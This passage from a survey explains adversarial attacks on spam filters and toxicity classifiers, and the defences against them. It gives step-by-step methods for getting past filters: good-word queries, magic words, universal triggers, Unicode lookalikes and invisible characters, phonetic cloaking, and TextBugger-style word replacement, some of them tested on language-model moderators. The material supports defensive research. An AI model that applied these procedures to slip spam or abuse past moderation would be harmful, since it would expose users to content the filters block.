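2. Remove the words of the legitimate message that are not in the spam, then add words from the spam, one at a time, until the filter blocks the result. The last two versions now differ by a single word and lie on either side of the threshold.
3. Add each dictionary word in turn to the version that is just blocked. If the message now passes, the added word is good.

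Suppose a spammer tries this on the small filter, starting from "meeting agenda attached" and "free prize click". Removing the three good words leaves an empty message with a ratio of 1, which passes. Adding "click" raises the ratio to 4, and the filter blocks it. The spammer can now test other words alongside "click". "Regards" lowers the ratio to 0.8, so the message passes and the spammer has found a good word. "Award" lowers it only to 2, so the filter still blocks the message and the spammer misses this weaker good word.

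If the spammer had added "free" instead of "click", the ratio would have been 10. Even "regards" would then have left it at 2, and the search would have found nothing. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that their method can fail this way, but it rarely failed on filters with nearly 290,000 features. A spammer can also start again with a different pair of messages.

The basic version, First-N, stops once it has found a set number of good words. Best-N goes on to look for the strongest ones. It adds a spam word to the test message, so that only a good word that outweighs it can get the message through. By trying different spam words, it gradually separates the strong good words from the weak ones.

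| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Counterproductive | Counterproductive | None |
| Frequent words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | None |
| Frequency ratio | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 | None |
| First-N | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Whether the shorter lists are worth the queries depends on how much mail the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

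The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% fewer unaltered spam messages, but it was much easier to fool by querying. Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 in naive Bayes. That word alone provided almost two thirds of the score change needed to get the median spam message through. However, the average good word was about equally strong in both filters. A spammer who guesses will mostly pick average words, which helps explain why maximum entropy was more resistant except when the spammer could search for the strongest ones.

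Limiting the size of the weights should therefore help. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100% more words, though the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) found a similar effect on 75,419 emails. All the classifiers it compared did well without an attack, but those with more even weights did better under attack because an attacker had to change more words.

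Logistic regression can be the stronger choice. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) compares it with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes by the widest possible margin. The attacker knows both filters completely and may change up to a fixed number of words to minimise the spam score. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that the two were equally accurate on unaltered mail, but logistic regression withstood the added words better. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail therefore gives little indication of how it will perform under this attack.

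### Magic words

Another method is to calculate which features should change and then look for words that would change them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced this as the "magic word" attack in *Crafting Adversarial Email Content against Machine Learning Based Spam Email Detection* (2021), and Tang and Li describe the steps.

The attacker first trains an SVM on a collection of spam and ham. Its features are TF-IDF values, which are high when a word is frequent in the message but rare in the collection as a whole. The attacker then takes some spam messages and alters their feature values by projected gradient descent. If s(x) is the spam score of a feature vector x, each step has the form

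x_new = Π(x − α∇s(x))

The gradient ∇s(x) points in the direction that raises the score fastest, so the method moves the feature vector a small distance α in the opposite direction. The projection Π then brings the result back within the permitted limits. These steps repeat until the SVM classifies the vector as ham.

Usually no message has exactly these feature values, so the attacker makes two lists, one of the words whose features changed most in successful attempts and one of the words that occur only in ham. The magic words are those on both lists. They were absent from the original spam, so their features rose from zero, and a spammer can make that part of the calculated change in a real message by adding the words.

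Adding words to a real message can also lower the values of its other features. In the common version of TF-IDF that Vakanski (2023) teaches in *AML in Cybersecurity*, the first factor is a word's count divided by the length of the message. Every added word therefore lowers the values of "free" and "prize", which helps the spammer.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues evaluated the attack in 2022 at three levels of attacker knowledge. In the white-box case, the target was the same SVM that the words came from. In the gray-box case, it could be an SVM with a different feature extraction method. In the black-box case, it was a decision tree, logistic regression, a small neural network or a combination of the three. Tang and Li report that the attack was effective in all three settings but give no success rates for them. The black-box result matters most for real spam because it suggests that words found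 on a private filter can work against a different type of filter.

### Universal triggers

A neural classifier has no list of good words to read off, but some short sequences push it towards a chosen class whatever text follows. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, call them universal adversarial triggers and search for the sequence t_adv that minimises the average loss

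E[L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t))]

Here t is a text from the dataset, f(t_adv; t) is the classifier's output when the trigger precedes t, and ỹ is the class the attacker wants. The loss L is small when the classifier predicts ỹ. Averaging the loss over many texts makes the trigger universal.

The search starts with a meaningless trigger, such as "the the the", in front of a batch of texts. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger token's vector and uses it to estimate how much swapping in each other token in the vocabulary would lower the loss. This estimate treats the network as linear near the current trigger. The program tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats the process on further batches. In effect, the attacker recalculates a list of good words at each step, because the value of a word depends on the words around it.

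Wallace and colleagues tested this on film reviews and barred words that express an opinion, since adding "amazing" to a bad review would be a trivial way to make it look positive. The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. Another three-word trigger reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

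Searching for a trigger requires white-box access, but anyone can copy a finished one, and it may work on models that its inventor never examined. Wallace and colleagues tested this on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They chose single-word triggers using two models and then tried them on a third. On sentence pairs where the second did follow, the triggers reduced the third model's accuracy by about 90 percentage points on average, slightly more than they did for the other two.

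One of those triggers was "nobody", which made a model classify 99.43% of such pairs as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to biases in the dataset, from which the models learned to associate certain words with certain answers. But "nobody" can also negate a sentence, so it is a less clear case of feature corruption than "zoning tapping fiennes", which doesn't change the reviewer's opinion.

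*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that triggers like these are ungrammatical and that simple checks can detect them. The study aims to generate natural-sounding triggers, which would be harder to filter out, and to retrain models on them. Its only test case is sentiment analysis.

### Added words against transformer filters

Tang and Li (2025) tried magic words on their fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT filters. They took 11 words from an SVM trained on the Enron emails and 23 from one trained on LingSpam, a collection drawn mainly from a linguistics mailing list. They inserted the words into spam at various positions, either as a list or in sentences. They expected sentences to work better because transformers take account of word order.

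The table gives the share of all Enron spam that passed as ham after two rounds of training.

| Position of the added text | GPT-2, word list | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, word list | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| After the second sentence | 25.0% | 23.4% | 16.9% | 23.2% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
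| End | 5.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| No added text | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Sentences had a clear advantage only near the beginning. The LingSpam results followed the same general pattern, with 100% success at the beginning and much less at the end. Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to the models' use of earlier text as context for later text.

A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that both filters read only the first 32 tokens of a message. The Enron list contains rare names such as "reactionsnet", which a subword tokeniser splits into several parts, so its 11 words probably fill most of the 32 tokens. The LingSpam list is twice as long. When the added words come first, little or none of the actual spam may reach the filter, and when they come at the end of a long message, they never reach it. The 100% success rate may therefore come from the words displacing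 the spam rather than outweighing it. Adding the same number of neutral words at the beginning would have helped separate the two effects.

The Enron words are also unlikely to work elsewhere. They include "enrononline", which identifies one company's mail but would have little effect on a filter trained on another company's. Even so, between a third and a half of the spam got through after the first sentence, which is a warning about fine-tuned filters. A second round of training did not reliably help, and in several cases it made the attack more successful.

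BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and Tang and Li leave newer models to future work. Their experiment also provides little evidence about language models that classify by following a prompt. Such a model doesn't learn to recognise ham from one labelled collection, so an attacker can't pick out words unique to that collection. But the attacker can add instructions as well as good words.

### Defences and their costs

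A block of unrelated words is itself a sign of spam. Karlberger and colleagues mention an algorithm, Bayesian Noise Reduction, that detects such additions. Lowd and Meek doubt that detection alone can succeed, because a spammer can search the web for paragraphs with many good words and paste those in instead.

They are also sceptical about making the filter's answers slightly random to frustrate queries, because a program can send each test several times and average the answers, while the randomness causes extra mistakes on everyone's mail. But *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* found that a small amount of noise significantly reduced people's ability to get a spam template past a filter. Noise may hinder someone who edits messages by hand more than someone who automates the search.

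Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. In their attack, they added words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message until it passed the filter, giving up after 100 words. Against the original filters, the First-N lists reduced the amount of blocked spam by 62.5% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maximum entropy. After retraining on 5,000 messages that included attacked spam, both filters again blocked about as much as before the attack. Lowd and Meek had to give the new messages extra weight so that the 500,000 older ones didn't outweigh them. The defence also works only if the operator can retrain faster than spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek assume and hope is the case.

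Retraining on padded spam also weakens the good words as evidence of ham, as happened to "meeting" in the earlier example. If the small filter's owner adds 40 copies of "free prize click meeting agenda attached regards" to the training data, labelled as spam, the likelihood ratio of that message rises from 0.64 to about 441. But the spam probability of a real colleague's "meeting agenda attached" also rises, from 0.8% to 43%.

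Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, describe a larger test of retraining by Webb and colleagues on about a million messages. Four filters that had been up to 98% accurate on normal mail were only 50 to 75% accurate on spam mixed with portions of legitimate messages. Training them on equal amounts of normal and mixed mail improved their accuracy on the mixed messages.

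Jorgensen and colleagues propose judging the parts of a message separately, so that harmless text in one part cannot cancel spam in another. In multiple-instance learning, each email is a "bag" of segments, and the filter labels it spam if at least one segment is spam, and ham otherwise. If the small filter cut the padded message after "click", the first part would still have a ratio of 400, unaffected by the four good words in the second.

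Jorgensen and colleagues' simplest version cuts each email in half, because they assumed that spammers usually put good words at the beginning or end to keep the offer legible. A spammer can evade this by spreading the good and bad words across both halves. If one half contained "free" and three good words, and the other contained "prize click" and three good words, the small filter would score the halves 0.08 and 0.32 and pass both. They therefore also tried three methods that ignore position. One sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and ham-like groups. The other two compare the message with an average spam message and an average ham message.

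Filters that block a whole email because of one bad segment can also block legitimate mail, since a harmless message may contain a passage that resembles spam when read alone. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best of these filters had a precision of 0.772 and a recall of 0.743 with all the selected good words added. That filter caught about three quarters of the attacked spam, but nearly a quarter of what it blocked was legitimate.

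A more drastic defence is to stop counting good words at all. An early review by Virus Bulletin describes a partial version, which treats a word as neutral if an attacker could easily guess that the user's mail contains it. Fleshman and colleagues apply the idea to every good word. Their filter is a logistic regression that labels a message spam when

w·x ≥ |b|

where x records which words are present, w contains their weights and |b| is the threshold. After each training step, the program sets any negative weight to zero. An added word can then raise the sum or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The same guarantee holds for a neural network if both the weights of the final layer and the values that enter it are non-negative.

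Fleshman and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knew the filter's weights and could add any words. Adding seven words got every message past ordinary logistic regression on a 2006 email collection, and four were enough on a 2007 collection. The attack never succeeded against the non-negative filter, but accuracy on unaltered mail fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the second. On the 2006 mail, the share of spam missed rose from less than 1% to 18%.

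The loss occurs because good words are useful evidence when nobody is abusing them. In the small filter, a note containing "free", "attached" and "regards" has a ratio of 0.4 and passes. If the filter ignores good words, the note's ratio is 10, the same as a spam message in which "free" is the only listed word. The filter must then block both messages or let both through.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest running an ordinary filter alongside a non-negative one and switching to the non-negative filter when an attack seems to be under way. This would limit the loss of accuracy, as long as the operator can recognise the attack in time. But the non-negative filter stops only attackers who add words. A spammer can still get past it by removing the words that suggest spam, or by changing them so that the filter no longer recognises them.

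## Obfuscation: changing how words are written

Obfuscation keeps every word of the harmful message but changes how some of them are written, so that people still recognise them but the classifier does not. Most people read "resaercher" as "researcher" almost without noticing, but a classifier that looks words up in a table has no entry for it. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *TEXTBUGGER* that there are about 26ⁿ possible strings of n letters, far more than the words in any dictionary. Almost any misspelling therefore produces an unknown word or, with a subword tokeniser, a different series of fragments.

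In the small filter, a disguised word simply drops out of the score.

| Text of the message | Likelihood ratio | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|
| free prize click | 400 | 0.9975 |
| "free" disguised | 40 | 0.976 |
| "free" and "prize" disguised | 4 | 0.80 |
| All three words disguised | 1 | 0.50 |
| "free" and "prize" disguised, "meeting" added | 0.8 | 0.44 |

With all three words disguised, the message only just passes at a threshold of 0.5. No further disguise could lower its score, because obfuscation removes evidence of spam without adding evidence of ham. If the filter assumed that spam was twice as common as ham, it would give the same message a spam probability of 0.67 and block it. A spammer can do better by combining obfuscation with good words. Once "free" and "prize" are disguised, one good word is enough to get the message through, whereas the undisguised message needed four.

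Other classifiers may not treat an unrecognised word as neutral. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* describes tests in which Google's Perspective service, which scores comments for toxicity, gave most misspelt and random words a score of 34%.

A fixed respelling also stops working once the filter has been trained on it. Suppose the small filter's owner adds 20 spam messages to the training data, all with the same respelling of "free". No legitimate message contains it, so with the smoothing described earlier its likelihood ratio would be about 21, twice that of "free" itself. The spammer then needs a new spelling, but many are available.

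### Ways of disguising a word

The simplest disguises swap, drop, repeat or insert letters. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* cites research showing that people can, with some effort, read fairly long words with scrambled letters, especially if the first and last letters stay in place. Attack programs therefore often leave those two letters unchanged and skip very short words.

Spaces or punctuation inside a word disrupt how the text is divided into tokens. One space splits a word in two, and a space after every letter reduces it to single letters. Li and colleagues split only words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two ordinary words. Removing the spaces between words disrupts the same step, and researchers have used this against hate-speech models.

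An attacker can replace a letter with a lookalike that computers store as a different character. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate numbers for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. A reader can't tell them apart on screen, but to a program they are as different as "a" and "q". Digits and symbols that resemble letters have the same effect, though readers are more likely to notice them.

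Unicode also contains characters with no visible form, such as the zero-width space, which marks a point where a line may break. If a sender puts one inside "free", the word looks the same, but the program receives five characters instead of four and no longer finds the word in its table. This is the clearest case of feature corruption among the disguises, because the reader doesn't have to work out the intended word. Spammers can also hide characters with email formatting.

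Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, compared 12 ways of disguising words on four collections of social media posts. They trained 12 types of detector, from logistic regression to a small version of BERT, and measured the relative fall in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The table shows the smallest and largest fall among the four collections for eight of the disguises. Each figure is an average over the detectors and several ways of choosing which words to alter.

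| Disguise | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| Hyphen between all letters | 13 to 25% |
| Space between all letters | 10 to 21% |
| One letter replaced by an asterisk | 12 to 14% |
| All vowels dropped | 10 to 14% |
| Two letters swapped | 9 to 13% |
| Digits for similar letters | 6 to 12% |
| Mathematical symbols for similar letters | 3 to 7% |
| Alternating capitals | 1 to 4% |

Hyphens and spaces generally did the most damage. Aggarwal and Zesch suspect this has to do with how the detectors handle parts of words, but they leave the question open. Mathematical symbols had little effect because only some letters have a suitable one. Alternating capitals had almost no effect because most of the detectors convert text to lower case first. Capitals can matter when a classifier skips that step. Li and colleagues found that changing "no" to "No" affected how a classifier labelled film reviews.

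### Spelling by sound

Writers can also replace a word with something that sounds like it. This is especially easy in Chinese, where many characters sound the same or similar. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, call this phonetic cloaking and distinguish four forms, in which the substitute is another Chinese character, Latin letters, a digit or a mixture of these. For example, the digit 4 (sì) can stand for the character meaning "to die" (sǐ), which differs only in tone.

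Substituting another character works differently from ordinary misspelling. The new character is valid, so the classifier doesn't encounter an unknown token, and the sentence may even make sense. In one example, the characters literally mean that a building is sheltered from the wind, but read aloud, they sound like a sentence calling someone an idiot who has gone crazy.

Guo and colleagues collected 500 comments with such replacements from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Half were offensive. The other half contained harmless wordplay or typing errors, so a model could not do well just by flagging every odd spelling. Of the seven language models tested, o3-mini had the highest F1, at 0.672. Of the comments it flagged, 88% were offensive, but it caught only 54% of the offensive ones. GPT-4o falsely flagged 6 of the 250 harmless comments but missed 141 of the 250 offensive ones.

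Replacement by another character was the hardest form to detect. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored an F1 of 0.574 on these comments and 0.891 on those with Latin letters, which look out of place in a Chinese sentence. The scores for digits and mixtures are less certain because the collection has only about 30 comments of each kind.

Guo and colleagues asked five models to reason step by step before answering, which lowered the F1 of all five. The models reasoned carefully about the literal meaning. In the sheltered building example, GPT-4o even checked the sentence for an offensive homophone and concluded there was none.

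Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, helped more. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), which disguises offensive sentences by rule instead of collecting real ones, had already tried it because two sentences that sound alike should have almost the same pinyin. According to Guo and colleagues, *ToxiCloakCN* judged the method ineffective. On their own set of comments, adding pinyin without tone marks reduced the number that GPT-4o missed from 141 to 125, and the number that Qwen2.5-32B missed from 119 to 105. Even with pinyin, GPT-4o missed half of the offensive comments.

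### Choosing the words to alter

Disguising every word would make a message hard to read, so an attacker needs to find the few that most affect the classifier's decision. Li and colleagues fooled their own toxicity classifiers at most 1.4% of the time when they altered a random 10% of the words in each comment, but 82.5 to 94.8% of the time when their program used the classifier's gradients to choose about the same share of words.

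Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, use gradients to choose individual characters. Their attack requires white-box access. At each position, the input has an entry of 1 for the character that is there and 0 for every other character in the alphabet. If J is the classifier's loss, which rises as the classifier becomes less confident of the right class, then replacing character a with character b changes the loss by approximately

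∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters at that position. One computation of the gradient gives this estimate for every possible replacement. Without it, the attacker would have to test each replacement separately, and a message of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 of them. HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of replacements and uses beam search to find edits that work well together. It rejects any edit that produces another word in the vocabulary, since that would be more likely to change the meaning.

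Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the HotFlip attack on a classifier that sorts news items into four topics. In one item, replacing the last letter of "mood" changed the predicted topic from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). By altering up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier assign a wrong topic, with at least 90% confidence, to more than 90% of the items. People's accuracy on the same task fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

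The black-box version of TextBugger needs only the classifier's confidence scores:

1. Submit each sentence separately. Drop any sentence that the classifier puts in a different class from the whole text, and start with the one that gets the highest confidence.
2. Delete each word of that sentence in turn. The drop in confidence is the word's importance score.
3. Try five edits on the most important word and keep the one that lowers the confidence most. The edits are inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning.
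4. Move on to the next word until the label changes. Give up if the text is no longer similar enough to the original, as measured by comparing sentence vectors.

Given "free prize click", the program would disguise "free" or "prize" first, because deleting either lowers the small filter's spam probability more than deleting "click" does. The fifth edit is a form of synonym replacement, so TextBugger's results don't measure obfuscation alone. However, the program used this edit least often against toxicity detectors.

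Some systems highlight the words behind each decision to make it easier to check, and an attacker can use the highlighting to rank words by influence. Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, replace characters in the highlighted words with lookalikes, and also try to keep the highlighting similar so that an observer doesn't notice the attack. They changed two characters per text on average. Their best success rates were 79 to 80% on three collections of film reviews, news items and questions.

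### Tests on abuse detectors

Three older experiments on abuse detectors differ in what the attacker has to know. In the first, from February 2017, the attacker could see Perspective's scores. The researchers took nine sample phrases from the Perspective website and altered the most offensive words by inserting a dot, adding spaces, repeating a letter or swapping two. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. In one phrase, a single dot lowered the score from 86% to 2%. An edit that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of altered spellings.

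Nine hand-altered phrases can show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is. Perspective also performed somewhat better when the researchers altered the toxic words at random. Li and colleagues later ran a larger test on Wikipedia comments, in which TextBugger fooled Perspective 60.1% of the time by altering 5.6% of the words. Texts that they had prepared against their own logistic regression model, without querying Perspective, still fooled Perspective 38.1% of the time. People could still understand the altered texts. Across film reviews and Wikipedia comments, they correctly labelled 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones.

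In the second experiment, from 2019, the attacker never queried the target. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* trained a logistic regression model on about 1.8 million public comments and took the 50,000 words that the model most strongly associated with toxicity. Whenever one of these words appeared in a test comment, a program scrambled its inner letters, substituted lookalike characters or replaced it with a similarly spelt word. The paper also tested the method described earlier, appending runs of non-toxic words from the same comment. The table gives the share of toxic texts that a BERT classifier caught.

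| Attack | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 72.1% |
| Added harmless words | 88.2% | 65.0% |
| Disguised toxic words | 60.8% | 31.3% |

Disguising words was much more harmful here than adding words, but the comparison favours disguise because the added words were merely absent from the toxic lexicon. The researchers did not look for words that strongly suggested a harmless comment, although Lowd and Meek had done the equivalent for spam.

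They also checked whether the altered comments still seemed toxic. Ten people gave 800 ratings to altered and unaltered versions of 200 comments, and the ratings of the two versions did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The check covered both attacks together, so it provides little evidence about the most severe alterations on their own.

The third experiment, from 2022, replaced the computed lexicon with human judgement. Aggarwal and Zesch gave three people 100 hateful tweets and asked them to imagine trying to get each one past a detector. For each tweet, the participants picked three words to disguise, in order of priority. Aggarwal and Zesch combined the choices into a ranked list and used it to disguise one word per tweet in the collection that the 100 tweets came from.

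Disguising the words that people chose lowered the detectors' F1 by 13%, the same as disguising words chosen by a white-box method. Disguising a random word lowered it by 3%, and disguising every word longer than three letters lowered it by 16%. People can apparently guess which words matter without any access to the system. But the white-box ranking came from only one of the 12 types of detector, so it was not a worst case for the other 11. Disguising words from a fixed list of hateful words was nearly as effective, lowering F1 by 11%. The human choices remain untested on the other three collections, and on one of those the fixed list lowered F1 by only 1%.

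These experiments predate the use of large language models as moderators. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested such models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese text. It started from 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on real platforms until users reported them. Another language model rewrote groups of similar posts over 12 rounds, revising its strategy according to which versions got through. A rewrite counted as successful only if it passed moderation and the rewriting model, in a separate query, judged the harmful intent still recognisable. Across seven leading models, the success rate averaged 80.3% overall and 62.5% for abusive posts.

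The rewriting strategies included metaphors and coded expressions as well as homophones and split characters, so these rates are not for obfuscation alone. Jian and colleagues also did not measure false alarms, so a moderator that flagged every post would have had a perfect score.

### Undoing the disguise

The most direct defence is normalisation, which means restoring the plain spelling before classifying the text. A program can convert capitals to lower case, map lookalike characters to ordinary letters, delete invisible characters and remove punctuation inside words. If the small filter did this, "f.r.e.e" would again have a ratio of 10.

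Each rule covers only the disguises its designer foresaw. The rule in the 2019 experiment shortened any run of more than three identical letters, but left words with one doubled letter unchanged. Aggarwal and Zesch note that a simple pattern can detect hyphens or underscores between letters, but that detectors also need to withstand disguises nobody has listed yet.

Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. Cyrillic letters are ordinary in Russian, Persian spelling uses an invisible character, and a 4 is usually just a number. Searching for blocked words inside longer strings can flag harmless text too. Aggarwal and Zesch mention a man named Gaywood who could not use his name online because it contained a blocked word.

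A spelling checker is more flexible because it doesn't need a rule for each disguise. Li and colleagues ran their attack texts through a commercial checker that takes context into account. TextBugger's success rate fell from 60.1% to 35.6% against Perspective, and from 61.8% to 14.8% against a classifier built on an IBM service. But a checker can turn an unusual name or a harmless typo into an offensive word, and the 2017 study warned that this defence might increase false alarms.

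If the disguise is itself a real word, such as "duck" in place of a swear word, only the context can reveal it. The 2019 study therefore trained a network to predict the original word from the characters of the disguised one and the words around it. A classifier that used the network's output as its features caught 64.2% of the disguised Wikipedia comments, compared with 60.8% for BERT. The gain was small even though the network had been trained on the same types of disguise.

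### Character-level models and adversarial training

Misspelling can fool a model that reads characters instead of looking up whole words, even though such a model has no unknown words. HotFlip's attack succeeded 98% of the time against a news classifier of this kind. The model computes a vector for any string of letters, but a small edit can move that vector close to those of words with different meanings. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that after one letter of "local" had changed, the closest words were "moral" and "coral". After the last letter of "talk" had changed, they were "tall" and "tale".

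Adversarial training adds texts altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their classifier on HotFlip's character replacements, which reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%. The classifier's error rate on unaltered news also fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random replacements reduced the attack's success rate only to 96%, so the training examples have to come from a strong attack.

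Li and colleagues report much better results from adversarial training, which cut TextBugger's success rate against their toxicity classifiers from 82.5–94.8% to 11.0–27.6%. One likely reason is that they tested the retrained classifiers on existing attack texts, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues made new attacks on the retrained classifier. A real attacker can also adapt to the new classifier, so Ebrahimi and colleagues' higher figure is probably the better guide.

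In the 2019 experiment, BERT caught 60.8% of disguised toxic comments before training on disguised words and 69.7% after, still far below the 91.4% for unaltered toxic comments. The same program produced the training and test disguises, which should have made the task easier. An attacker who used a different lexicon or new kinds of edit would produce comments unlike those in the training data.

Recent results on Chinese text suggest that training on large collections of real posts doesn't solve this problem. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on moderation data from real platforms. The success rate of their adaptive attack fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

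An attacker who expects these defences can also replace words with others of similar meaning instead of misspelling them. In Li and colleagues' tests, the spelling checker restored fewer than 10% of the words that the TextBugger program had replaced in this way, because the replacements were usually spelt correctly.

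## Synonym replacement and rewriting: changing the words themselves

Synonym replacement swaps the words that count against a message for words with similar meanings. Against the small filter, a spammer can change "free prize click" to "complimentary award press" one word at a time.

| Text of the message | Likelihood ratio | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|
| free prize click | 400 | 0.9975 |
| complimentary prize click | 60 | 0.984 |
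| complimentary award click | 3 | 0.75 |
| complimentary award press | 0.6 | 0.375 |

The message passes after the third replacement. Disguising all three words lowered the ratio only to 1. Replacement can lower it further because "award" and "press" are weak good words. Their other senses might explain this, for instance if colleagues congratulate each other on awards and write to the press. The filter keeps one count per word, whatever its sense, so the spammer benefits from the harmless uses.

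The substitutions also make the sentence less clear and less tempting, though the recipient can probably still tell that there is an offer. "Complimentary" still means free of charge, but an award usually recognises an achievement, whereas anyone can win a prize. "Press" suits a button better than a link, and after "award" a reader may take it to mean newspapers.

### An automated attack on spam filters

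Karlberger and colleagues wrote a program that makes such replacements without human help:

1. Look up each word's spam probability in a private copy of SpamAssassin, trained on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 ham messages. Select the words above a threshold, set at 60% or 80%.
2. Determine from the sentence whether the word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and look it up in WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms. "Car" belongs to five sets, one of which contains "automobile" and another "elevator car". Broader terms, such as "motor vehicle", are also candidates.
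3. Use a second language program to decide which sense the word has in this message, and keep only the synonyms for that sense. If the program can't decide, keep them all.
4. Replace the word with the candidate that has the lowest spam probability, or with a random one.

The random choice of replacements is meant to slow down retraining. If the small filter's owner adds 20 copies of "complimentary award press", labelled as spam, to the training data, the message's ratio rises from 0.6 to about 8.9 and the filter blocks it. A spammer who varies the replacements spreads the effect of retraining over more words. Karlberger and colleagues calculated that their program could produce 992 versions of an average message.

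They tested it on 100 spam messages from May 2007. They first removed all headers except the subject line, converted the messages to plain text and corrected any words the spammers had already disguised. In the most aggressive setting, the program also replaced a letter with a lookalike in very suspicious words that had no better synonym. The table shows how many of the 100 messages each filter missed.

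| Setting | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Words above 80% replaced | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Words above 60% replaced | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Words above 60% replaced at random | 32 | 54 | 21 |
| Words above 60% replaced, some letters disguised | 32 | 56 | 23 |

The attack more than doubled the number of messages that DSPAM missed, but had much less effect on the other two filters. Disguised letters contributed little, since they got at most three more messages past any filter.

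SpamAssassin missed few extra messages even though the attack worked well on its Bayesian component. The share of messages with that component's highest spam score fell from 30% to 2%, and the share with its lowest rose from 10% to 25%. But a single link on a block list could add more than 10 points, so even a message with the lowest Bayesian score, −2.6, would be well above the threshold of 5. DSPAM relied much more on the wording. Karlberger and colleagues suspect that Gmail, like SpamAssassin, also used other evidence. To get past such filters, a spammer would also have to keep changing the links or host the advertised pages on hijacked computers.

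Many of the replacements were poor. With the threshold at 60%, the program tried to replace 36 words in an average message, but found fewer than two synonyms per word and none for 23% of them. Brand names have no synonyms, and other words received implausible ones, such as "nexus" for "link" and "locomote" for "go". In an advertisement for a diet product, "weight loss results" became "weight passing results". Karlberger and colleagues suggest that a person could pick out the versions that sound reasonable. They measured how many altered messages got through but didn't ask readers to judge them, so their results don't show how many would still have persuaded anyone to buy.

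### How attack programs choose replacements for neural classifiers

A neural classifier has no table of word scores to look up, and a word's effect depends on the words around it. Attack programs therefore query the classifier as they edit. Most follow the same four steps:

1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word in turn and record how far the classifier's confidence falls.
2. **Generate candidates.** Find possible replacements for the most influential word.
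3. **Filter them.** Discard candidates that spoil the grammar or change the meaning of the sentence too much.
4. **Search greedily.** If any remaining candidate changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

Three well-known programs, PWWS, TextFooler and BAE, differ mainly in the first three steps. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, and *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) introduced BAE. Both programs rank words only by the effect of deleting them. In the small filter, this ranks "free" and "prize" equally, since each has a ratio of 10. But replacing "prize" with "award" divides the odds by 20, while replacing "free" with "complimentary" divides them by less than 7. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through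 Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, which combines the effect of deleting a word with the effect of replacing it with its best synonym, so it would start with "prize".

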